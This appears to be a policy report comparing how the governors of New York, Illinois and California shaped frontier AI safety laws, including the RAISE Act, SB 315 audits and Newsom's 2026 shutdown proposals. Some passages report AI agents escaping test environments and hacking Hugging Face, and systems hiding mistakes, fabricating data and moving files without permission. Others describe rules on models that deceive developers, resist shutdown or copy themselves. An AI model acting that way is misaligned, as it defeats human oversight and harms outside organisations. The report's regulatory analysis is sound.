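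Her draft also removed the provision on distillation, which the sponsors had written with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's unnamed sources said. That overstates what the original bill would have done. It applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so it would have covered DeepSeek only if the company had passed that threshold. Distilling a single model for $6 million would not have been enough. The final law can still cover some Chinese developers, because its revenue test counts the revenue of affiliated companies, and a branch of a large technology group could easily meet it.

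Gounardes and Bores had wanted a stricter law than California's from the start. They saw SB 53 as a minimum, and copying it in New York risked making it the most that any other state would require. Another objection was that copying it would do little for New Yorkers in practice. Copying another state's privacy law gives residents new rights, but New Yorkers could already read the safety frameworks that SB 53 required developers to publish. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between Hochul signing her own version and vetoing the bill.

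That objection goes a little too far, because a copy of California's law would have let New York's attorney general sue a company that California's attorney general chose to leave alone. It would also have stayed in force if California later weakened its own law. Still, the objection helps to explain why the sponsors did not simply give in. In the numerical example at the start of this report, legislators accept a governor's final offer because the alternative is no law. Here, California's law already bound the companies, so the sponsors had little to lose by refusing a copy of it. Their threat to walk away was more believable than if New York had acted first.

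For several days, neither side seemed willing to move. Three unnamed people with knowledge of the talks told City & State that Hochul's office had presented the rewrite as a final offer, that leaders would not accept it and that a veto looked likely. All three may have had reasons to exaggerate the risk, since reports of a likely veto put pressure on a governor. On 12 December more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill unchanged (Field, 2025, *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*).

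### What the sponsors won back

Hochul, Gounardes and Bores reached an agreement the following week. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) dated the revised bill to Friday 19 December, the day she signed. The agreement kept the California text she had proposed as the base and added several stricter provisions. The table compares the bill that passed, her offer as reporters described it, and the final law.

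| Provision | Passed bill, June 2025 | Hochul's offer, 9 December | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing unsafe models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
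| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, sooner if death is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Oversight office | None; reports go to the attorney general and the emergency services division | None reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by developers |
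| Effective date | 90 days after signing | Not reported | 1 January 2027 |

The sponsors treated the result as a win. In *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". The New York State Senate's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), listed the ways the law went beyond California's, including the 72-hour deadline, the new office and the larger fine for repeat violations.

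The office is probably the most valuable of these. SB 53 left California's legislature to decide whether to extend the law to more companies. New York's office can write its own rules, and may consider making developers publish or report more than the law requires. Large developers must register with the office and pay their share of its costs before they can operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew every two years, and a private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The office could restore some of what the sponsors lost in December or do very little, depending on who runs it and what the governor wants.

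The shorter deadline matters less than it appears to, because the final law also changed which incidents developers must report. Under the bill the legislature passed, developers would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under the final law, as under SB 53, they must report the theft only if it results in death or injury, so the 72 hours may not begin until months after the theft.

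The only incident a developer must report before any harm occurs is a model deceiving it to get around its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The sponsors also kept the rule that a developer must report once it has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so a company cannot postpone a report by prolonging its investigation.

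Some of the gains came from changing a few words. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they "approach" various risks, and Hochul's draft did the same. The final law requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" those risks. This should make it harder to satisfy the law with a page of general principles, though developers still decide what their plans contain.

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but the final RAISE Act does not, so New York's law is not stricter in every respect. New York's legislature had removed similar protections from the bill in June, and Hochul's rewrite did not restore them, even though it nearly copied SB 53.

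Hochul's rewrite cut penalties by 90% from the bill the legislature passed. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a repeat violation fell from $30 million (6% of revenue) to $3 million (0.6%). The final law also omits a provision that would have let the attorney general seek a court order to stop a violation. This matters because a large company might find it cheaper to pay $3 million than to change its plans.

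The change from a computing-cost threshold to a revenue threshold affects startups most. A company might raise $2 billion from investors, spend $300 million training a model and have almost no customers. The original bill would have required it to follow every safety rule. Under the final law, it must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but does not need a safety framework. The law's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so the company would not be fined even if it failed to report an incident.

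Press accounts sometimes described the law as tougher than it is. Bloomberg Government reported that AI developers would be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems enabled, but the final law creates no such liability. It penalizes companies for missing or misleading documents, unreported incidents and failure to follow their own plans, and victims cannot sue under it.

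### The amending law of March 2026

Hochul signed the bill as it had passed in June. The changes were left to a chapter amendment, which the legislature had to pass in the new session. In January 2026, the published text of the RAISE Act still contained the ban on unsafe models and the $30 million fines, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned clients.

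The amending bill, S 8828, repeals the whole article of law that the RAISE Act created and replaces it with a new one, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Legislators introduced it on 8 January. The Senate passed it on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislature passed the agreed changes even though its members had voted overwhelmingly for the stricter text nine months earlier.

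S 8828 also moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026. On a literal reading, the sponsors' version seems to have been in force for eight days before Hochul signed its replacement. The attorney general had no practical reason to enforce it, since both houses had already voted to repeal it.

### The reasons Hochul gave

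In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She said she had agreed with the legislature to make "certain clarifications".

The objection has some merit. The original bill required developers to use "appropriate" safeguards and forbade "unreasonable" risk without defining either word, so a company deciding whether to release a model could not know how a court would interpret these terms. Anthropic had made a similar complaint about SB 1047 in 2024. The final law lists ten subjects that developers' safety plans must cover, which makes compliance easier to check.

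Hochul's objection that the bill lacked detail accounts for the list of subjects in the final law and perhaps for the office's power to write rules, but her other changes made the law milder without making it clearer. She could have defined unreasonable risk, or told an agency to define it, but she removed the ban instead. Lowering the fine from $30 million to $3 million did not make it more precise, and the $100 million computing threshold was already as precise as the revenue test that replaced it. The amendment also repeals the original law, so "clarifications" is an odd description of it.

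Berman and Oberfield also credited Hochul with softening developers' liability by letting them argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, but that provision was already in the bill the legislature passed.

Hochul gave a more convincing reason in her public statement, where she said the law built on California's and created "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. The text she proposed supports this, since its wording almost certainly came from California's SB 53. That law gave her a complete statute that another Democratic governor had approved and that large developers were already preparing to follow. Newsom's influence therefore extended to New York, because Wiener had left liability for catastrophes out of SB 53 after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul proposed SB 53's text as the basis for her own state's law.

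Uniformity is a good reason for states to use the same definitions and format for published documents, but a weaker reason to refuse additional duties. Differences between state rules cause the most trouble when a company cannot satisfy both, and none of the provisions Hochul removed would have created such a conflict. A company could have obeyed a New York ban on unsafe releases without violating SB 53. The final law shows that she accepted this to some degree, because a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day one.

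### Lobbyists and donors

The technology industry asked for what Hochul proposed. Julie Samuels, who leads the trade group Tech:NYC, told City & State that if New York matched California, "we've just created a national standard". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that lobbyists had negotiated changes to bring the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that companies needed consistent rules.

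Lapowsky's unnamed sources said Tech:NYC had told lawmakers that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, and that Hochul's draft went further than the group had asked. Tech:NYC declined to comment. If the sources were right, Hochul's staff had not simply copied the group's requests. But Tech:NYC's public position was that New York should follow California, and it may have privately liked a few clauses in the original bill while still preferring that simpler outcome.

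How much companies spent lobbying Hochul is unclear. According to Lapowsky, the American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. Dayen reported that the group also texted residents, urging them to oppose the RAISE Act. The sponsors' press release claimed that opponents had spent "millions" to kill or weaken the bill, but gave no breakdown. Neither figure separates lobbying of the governor from lobbying of legislators. After 12 June, though, only Hochul could stop the bill or demand changes to it, so companies still fighting it had good reason to focus on her.

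Hochul was also raising money for her 2026 campaign. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, the investor whom critics had linked to Newsom's veto, had recently held fundraisers for her. Conway had opposed the RAISE Act for months. The connection is closer than any in the California case, because the fundraising overlapped with Hochul's decision and she proposed the text that the hosts' side wanted. Conway's known gift to Newsom's side came three years before the California veto.

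The bill's supporters also raised money for Hochul. Lapowsky reported that Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign shortly before she crossed out his bill, so if donations bought access, he had it too. Dayen's unnamed sources suspected that Hochul had delayed the bill to collect donations from both sides. The delay is weak evidence for this, because New York governors usually leave contentious bills until December. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that donations had "no impact on government decisions".

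Hochul did not publicly support the stricter bill in the summer and then abandon it after a fundraiser, which would have been the strongest sign of influence. She had also long tried to stay between progressive groups and business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025). In the same round of decisions, she signed a bill restricting how government agencies use AI and vetoed one on the privacy of health data. Earlier that month, Berman and Oberfield noted, she had signed bills on AI-generated performers in advertising and on the use of dead people's likenesses. Given this record, she might well have chosen a middle course on frontier AI without a donor's encouragement.

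### The campaign against Bores

Bores was running for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving. In the week of Hochul's offer, Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, began running ads against him. Conway also supported the group. Its affiliate Think Big, which paid for the first attack ad, accused Bores of writing a bill that would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe".

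The last of these charges is odd coming from investors who wanted lighter regulation. The group seems to have expected Manhattan Democrats to want protection from AI, and so attacked the RAISE Act as ineffective as well as costly.

Lapowsky suggested that the advertisements were also meant for Hochul, because the primary was still many months away. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," said one of the people who had read the redline. This is the most direct claim that the super PAC influenced Hochul, but it is an unnamed person's guess. The advertisements probably did not cause her offer, since they began the same week and her staff must have needed time to prepare a replacement for an entire bill. The threat of the super PAC's money, which had existed since August, is a more plausible influence. City & State observed that unhappy technology billionaires could turn on Hochul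 next.

Leading the Future may have influenced the negotiations through Bores instead. Once his opponents had made the RAISE Act the center of their campaign against him, a veto would have left him defending a bill that never became law. He therefore had strong personal reasons to reach a deal with Hochul and to avoid one that looked like surrender. The final agreement was close enough to California's law for Hochul to accept, with enough additions for Bores to say that he had "defeated last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". There is no evidence that he accepted worse terms because of the campaign, but Hochul would have known how much he needed her signature.

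Hochul's reelection campaign gave her reasons to sign some version of the bill. It had passed with large majorities in both parties, and an opponent could easily have campaigned on the fears in the parents' letter. A veto would have pleased the industry but exposed her to that attack. Signing the original text would have risked well-funded opposition over provisions that few voters could have named. A law based on SB 53 avoided both problems. The outcome fits well with her wanting another term, but it fits equally well with a sincere preference for moderate regulation.

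### Trump's executive order

On 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her offer, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. Congress had recently declined, for the second time that year, to bar states from making their own AI laws, leaving a proposed ban out of the annual defense bill. In the order, Trump warned states that the federal government might sue them over such laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, and told officials to develop a national framework that would replace state rules.

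An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state law. The administration would have to persuade a court that New York's law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute, and Congress had passed no such statute. Berman and Oberfield said it was an open question whether such lawsuits were viable. The order therefore made the RAISE Act riskier to defend but did not prevent Hochul from signing it.

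Hochul's offer came before the order, so the order cannot have prompted it. But Trump had publicly announced his plan that week, and her staff could have had it in mind. According to Lapowsky, some people in Washington were already suggesting SB 53 as a model for a national standard. If Congress adopted that idea, a New York law that matched SB 53 would have been more likely to survive.

Trump's 11 December order made it harder for Hochul to threaten a veto. Before it, she could have rejected the bill and told voters that the sponsors had been unreasonable. After it, a veto would have looked like obedience to Trump, in a state where he is unpopular and less than a year before her election. She had also spent months saying that New York had to lead because Washington would not. A governor has to accept a stricter bill when a veto would hurt her more politically. Within eight days of the order,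 Hochul accepted the 72-hour deadline, the new office and the larger fines.

The timing fits that explanation, but it would also fit an ordinary negotiation in which both sides conceded just before the deadline. City & State's sources still described a stalemate after Trump had signed the order, so the order did not change Hochul's position immediately. It also helped her argue for her text over the sponsors' original. Trump and the industry complained that companies faced a confusing patchwork of state laws, and Hochul could answer that New York and California now had nearly the same law. She made that argument when she signed.

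## Pritzker and the Illinois audit law

JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's legislators had dropped the same requirement from SB 53 a year earlier. It stayed in the Illinois bill, though Pritzker seems to have had little influence on the bill's wording.

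### What the law requires

The law takes its definitions, thresholds and most of its duties from the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As in the other two states, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. Where the earlier laws differ, Illinois legislators usually chose the stricter version. The Illinois column below follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

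| Provision | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
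| Protection for safety staff who report risks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| New oversight office | None | Yes, with power to write rules | None |

The law's rules on registration, incident reporting and whistleblowers take effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor take effect a year later.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days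 to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials have a right to see only the redacted version.

The auditor checks whether a company has kept its own promises but has no duty to judge whether its models are safe. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, made this point at the time of the signing in an interview with Dougherty (2026) for *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. He said a company could promise four precautions and take all four, and the model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world".

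Illinois also kept California's wording, which requires developers to describe how they "approach" each risk, instead of New York's, which requires detail on how they "handle" it. An auditor can check whether a company ran a particular test before every release, as it promised, but can hardly find that it broke a promise to take biological risks seriously. The audits therefore give cautious companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

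All three states let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard in place of some state duties. Morrison Foerster notes that only Illinois requires that standard to include independent audits. Developers therefore cannot use a federal standard to avoid being audited, though Congress could still override the Illinois law outright.

### How the audits got into the bill

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from the Chicago suburbs, filed her first frontier AI bill of the year on 3 February. Its official summary, in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports and a public computing cluster called ILCompute, but no audits. Representative Daniel Didech's House bill, HB 4705, added a child safety plan that outside parties would audit, according to Transformer's *AI’s next big blue battleground*.

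The two leading developers backed rival bills that spring. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded a developer from liability for 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. To qualify, the developer would only have had to publish a safety plan and not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card" in a statement quoted in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have required child protection plans and made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

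OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, later said the company's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. This is difficult to believe, because the shield was the bill's central provision and an OpenAI spokesperson had defended the bill's approach in April.

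SB 315 came out of private talks among legislators, companies and advocates, which followed two long Senate hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills. OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital. Edly-Allen had been sponsoring a Senate version of Didech's bill, which included protections for children. She told Moore (*Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, 2026) that she gave it up for SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the talks. Moore doesn't say whose red lines they were, but they were probably not Anthropic's, since the company had supported the stricter bill.

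The audits were added to the bill between February and mid-May. The Secure AI Project, which also co-sponsored SB 53 in California, is a likely source, but no published account names the person who proposed them. Edly-Allen defended the audits by saying the state needed "outside reporting rather than reporting from within".

The legislature then moved quickly. SB 315 had begun in January 2025 as a bill on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Edly-Allen replaced its entire text with an amendment filed on 11 May 2026. The Senate adopted that amendment and three more on 21 May and passed the bill the same day, 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The House passed it unchanged, 110 to 0, on 27 May. All five senators who voted no were Republicans, but the Republican leaders of both houses co-sponsored the bill. Bill Cunningham, the senator who had sponsored OpenAI's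 liability bill, was also a co-sponsor.

### Who opposed it

The trade groups failed to stop the bill this time. TechNet told a committee on 20 May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, wrote to legislators on the morning of the House vote. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, complained to WIRED of "untested auditors in a regulatory regime that's all liability and no standards".

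The objection about standards had some merit. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which the accounting profession has had decades to develop for company accounts but nobody has yet agreed on for frontier AI safety. Wisor expected the large accounting firms, or research groups such as METR that evaluate AI models, to take on the work. They have about eighteen months to prepare before the audits start in 2028. But the objection was weaker against SB 315 than it would have been against SB 1047, which would have required auditors to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

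That difference also helps explain Anthropic's support. In 2024 it objected to audits that covered all of SB 1047, including the duty of care. An Illinois auditor mainly checks a company against a document the company itself wrote. In a statement quoted in Government Technology's *Illinois Set to OK Regulatory Framework for Big AI Companies*, Anthropic said that SB 315 "takes the safety practices leading labs already follow voluntarily" and makes them a baseline for everyone.

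OpenAI had changed its position more. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it thought Congress should handle the matter. By May 2026, Lehane was telling WIRED that the company's policy was to seek a series of similar state laws. OpenAI praised SB 315 as "reverse federalism", in which states build a national framework by acting alike.

The legislature acted "in defiance of the Trump administration's warning to states to stand down", according to Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard*. The warning seems to have had little effect on Illinois Republicans, most of whom voted for the bill.

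### What an Illinois governor can do to a bill

Pritzker had more formal options than Newsom or Hochul. Under Article IV, section 9 of the Illinois constitution, the legislature must send a bill to the governor within 30 days of passing it, and he then has 60 days to act. If he does nothing, the bill becomes law. If he vetoes it, three fifths of the members of each house (36 of 59 senators and 71 of 118 representatives) can override him.

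He can also use an amendatory veto, returning the bill with specific recommendations for change. A simple majority of each house can accept the recommendations, and the bill becomes law once the governor certifies that the new text matches them. Three fifths of each house can instead pass the original bill. If the legislature does neither, the bill dies.

Legislators who dislike the governor's changes but cannot gather the three fifths needed for an override have good reason to accept them, because the alternative is no law. In New York, Hochul also makes the last offer, but she negotiated her changes in private, while an Illinois governor has to publish his. He also has less freedom to rewrite a bill. Hochul's first offer on the RAISE Act crossed out the whole text, but the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Klinger v. Howlett* (1972) that a governor may not use the amendatory veto to substitute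 a completely new bill.

SB 315 passed the Senate with 16 more votes than an override required and the House with 39 more. Those margins would have mattered more in Illinois than in New York or California. Illinois legislators overrode Governor Bruce Rauner's budget vetoes as recently as 2017. But Rauner was a Republican facing a Democratic legislature, and Democrats might have hesitated to override Pritzker, a fellow Democrat.

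### Pritzker's part in the outcome

There is no sign that Pritzker used or threatened to use any of these powers. On the evening of the House vote, he said on X that he intended to sign the bill and that Illinois was "leading the nation in holding Big Tech accountable". A governor who wanted concessions would have kept quiet, since the promise gave up most of his bargaining power. Pritzker signed the bill unchanged 40 days after the House vote, before his deadline.

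Accounts of the earlier talks don't give Pritzker a role either. Moore's account describes legislators, companies and lobbyists, and does not mention the governor's office. Transformer's reporter looked into a tip that industry lobbyists were pressing legislative leaders to soften the state's AI bills, and found no coordinated effort among the leaders "or at governor level". That reporting came before legislators had settled on SB 315, so it doesn't cover the last weeks of negotiation. Pritzker's staff may have commented privately in May, and someone in his office had almost certainly read the bill, given how quickly he promised to sign it. Most likely, he accepted a text that others had negotiated.

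Legislators may still have written the bill with Pritzker in mind, though no sponsor has said so. They had little reason to expect resistance, because he was already promoting several social media measures and a two-year moratorium on tax incentives for data centers. If they kept the audits partly because they thought he would sign, his known views helped keep the audits in the bill without any action on his part.

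Pritzker gave general reasons for signing the law. He said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws, but that many of them were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". He also argued that guardrails could benefit both industry and the public. He had no earlier veto to explain and no specific objection to answer, so his remarks contain little that can be tested against his conduct.

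### Ambition, money and the state's economy

WIRED described Pritzker as a potential presidential candidate, and he and Newsom would be competing for the same Democratic voters in 2028. Yet Pritzker signed a bill with audits in 2026, two years after Newsom vetoed one. National ambition gives a governor a reason to care what a national audience thinks, but it does not push him toward one kind of AI law, and that audience's views may have changed between the two decisions. Pritzker also had to consider Illinois voters, because the state has no term limits for governors and he had announced a run for a third term in November 2026.

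Polling suggests that the bill was politically safe to sign. Transformer reported that in a February survey by Impact Research, 59% of Democrats and 56% of independents in Illinois wanted more regulation of large technology companies, and 85% of the same group wanted legislation on catastrophic risks from AI. The Secure AI Project and Encode AI, which both favored such laws, paid for the survey. The figures probably overstate support, but even if the 85% figure were twenty points too high, a majority would still want legislation on catastrophic risks.

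Pritzker seems a good test of the donor explanation because of his wealth. He is an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune, largely pays for his own campaigns, and spent more than $170 million of his own money to win the office in 2018. A technology investor who threatened to stop giving would have had little influence over him. He signed the strictest audit rule in the country, as the donor explanation predicts for a governor who does not need the industry's money.

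No Illinois House member voted against the audit bill, although some should have if the prospect of losing donations made politicians reject audits. Legislators need donors, and technology money was plentiful in Illinois that year. A Meta political committee spent more than $560,000 on four candidates in state races, one of whom won, according to Transformer. A super PAC funded by Leading the Future and Ron Conway spent $2.52 million on two congressional candidates, one of whom lost. Some money also came from the other side, including $5,500 from a senior manager at Anthropic to Didech, the bill's House sponsor.

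Donors also disagreed about what they wanted from the governor. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was helping to fund Leading the Future while his company endorsed SB 315. Even a governor who depended on AI money would have heard OpenAI and Anthropic ask him to sign and Chamber of Progress object. The Illinois case therefore cannot show how Pritzker would have responded if the leading developers had united against the audits.

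The economic explanation fits somewhat better. Illinois hosts few frontier developers, so Pritzker had fewer jobs and less tax revenue to protect than Newsom did. The state does have data centers, but SB 315 regulates the companies that train models, not the facilities they use. A developer could not have escaped the law by leaving Illinois if it kept operating its models there. Legislators estimated that Illinois, California and New York together made up about 40% of the American AI market, roughly twice their share of the population.

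The same explanation applies to the legislators, who had no large local industry to defend either. It may explain why no one in Springfield fought over SB 315, but it does not show that a governor's economic worries decide whether audit requirements become law.

Pressure from national politicians seems, if anything, to have helped the bill, because Trump's opposition made it more appealing to a Democrat thinking about 2028. The week before the House vote, Trump had called off the signing of an AI executive order, saying he did not want to weaken the country's competitive edge. Pritzker blamed the president and Congress by name when he signed the bill.

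Too much had changed since 2024 to explain Pritzker's signature and Newsom's veto by any one of these differences between them. OpenAI had moved from opposing a state safety law to endorsing one with audits. Developers already had to publish frameworks in California and were preparing to do so in New York, so SB 315 added little work apart from the audits. The dangers had also become easier to describe. Didech told the audience at the signing that an AI system had already helped someone attack a municipal water utility, and he alluded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had called too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. None of this had happened when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A closer comparison is with Newsom in 2026, when he considered AI auditors under the same changed conditions but with the industry still in his state.

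## What Newsom and Hochul did in 2026

In 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a shutdown capability. In September 2026 he asked state agencies how California could require both. Kathy Hochul played down a moratorium on data centers in May, imposed one in July, and vetoed a much smaller AI measure in November. The industry in a governor's state changes little from one year to the next, so comparing each governor's decisions over time avoids one problem with comparing Newsom and Pritzker. The evidence about dangerous AI behavior, public opinion, and what the companies were asking for did change.

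### Two laws about auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had tried to add audits to SB 53 the year before. SB 813 sets up a system to certify independent organizations that assess AI models for safety and risk, known as independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence.

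Neither California law seems to require developers to hire an outside verifier. Nine days after signing them, Newsom asked his agencies to study whether large developers should have to use verification organizations, which would be unnecessary if SB 813 already required it. Illinois mandated audits first, starting in 2028, and left auditors to work out their standards in the meantime. TechNet complained there that auditors would have no standards or certification. California addresses that complaint by putting standards before any mandate, but outside checks remain optional for developers there until the legislature requires them.

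OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two bills, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article carried by Ya Libnan. OpenAI seems to have changed its position in the week Newsom signed them. The legislature's deadline for passing bills was 31 August, so the change came too late to affect the wording, but it let Newsom sign without opposing either of the best-known AI developers in his state.

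### The September order

Newsom had already issued two executive orders on AI that year, one in March on how state agencies buy it and one in May on the jobs it might eliminate. Neither was about catastrophic risk. Kuang reported a series of later incidents in which AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organizations' systems. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

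Alarm grew in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly and warned that the technology could kill all humans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in frontier development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The Indian Express' *California Governor issues executive order on AI safety* reported that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases, in which its systems had hidden mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission.

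Two days later Newsom signed Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its preamble cites the hacks, apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, and the company leaders who were asking for stricter rules. The order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application rules for verification organizations, and until 1 December 2027 to finish the groundwork for the second law. It also told the agency to advise Newsom by 16 November 2026 on at least four changes to state law:

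- Large frontier developers would host verification organizations inside their labs for regular audits and evaluations.
- Outside verifiers would check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", which an outside verifier would test on a continuing basis.
- Developers would have to report a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those of the kind that had just come to light.

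The fourth item suggests that SB 53 had failed its first serious test. Newsom would have had little reason to request a new definition of "critical safety incident" if the existing one clearly covered AI agents hacking other companies.

The order itself imposes no duty on AI companies. A governor can tell agencies what to study and how fast to work, but only the legislature can require a developer to accept an auditor or build a shutdown system.

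Newsom's 2026 proposals all concerned frontier models and their developers, which supports the critics who doubted the objection in his 2024 veto message that SB 1047 ignored small models. His demand for evidence holds up better, because by September 2026 AI agents had demonstrably broken into real companies. The break-ins were far less serious than the mass casualties SB 1047 was meant to prevent, but they involved developers losing control of their own systems, which is the failure a shutdown requirement addresses.

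### What the November report proposes

Newsom presented the agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November. Four experts advised on it: Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich of Stanford; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

Under the plan, the state would write the baseline safety standards that developers now set for themselves. Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests and run them during a model's training, development and deployment. They would also give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted audit report.

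Auditors have a reason to go easy on a developer that chooses and pays them. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the report's remedies. The state could revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence, and it would consider assigning auditors to companies itself. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, the public computing cluster that Wiener first proposed in 2024.

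| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, the current law | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developer writes a protocol and must take reasonable care | Developer writes its own framework | State sets a baseline |
| Outside checks | Audit every year | None | Continuing tests by licensed verifiers |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down a model | No requirement | Developer must be able to, and the state may order it in an emergency |
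| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Contractors and former employees added |
| AI that builds AI | No limit | No limit | State may cap it if it becomes dangerous |

The report goes further than the bill Newsom vetoed on several of these points, most clearly on the shutdown power. The new proposal would let officials halt a model and defend the decision in court afterward, whereas under the version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom, the attorney general would have had to ask a judge for an order.

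The developer would act first, following a tested plan worked out with its cloud providers to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Outside testers would check that the model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. If the company failed or refused to contain a grave danger, officials could order the model stopped, provided they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it when the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

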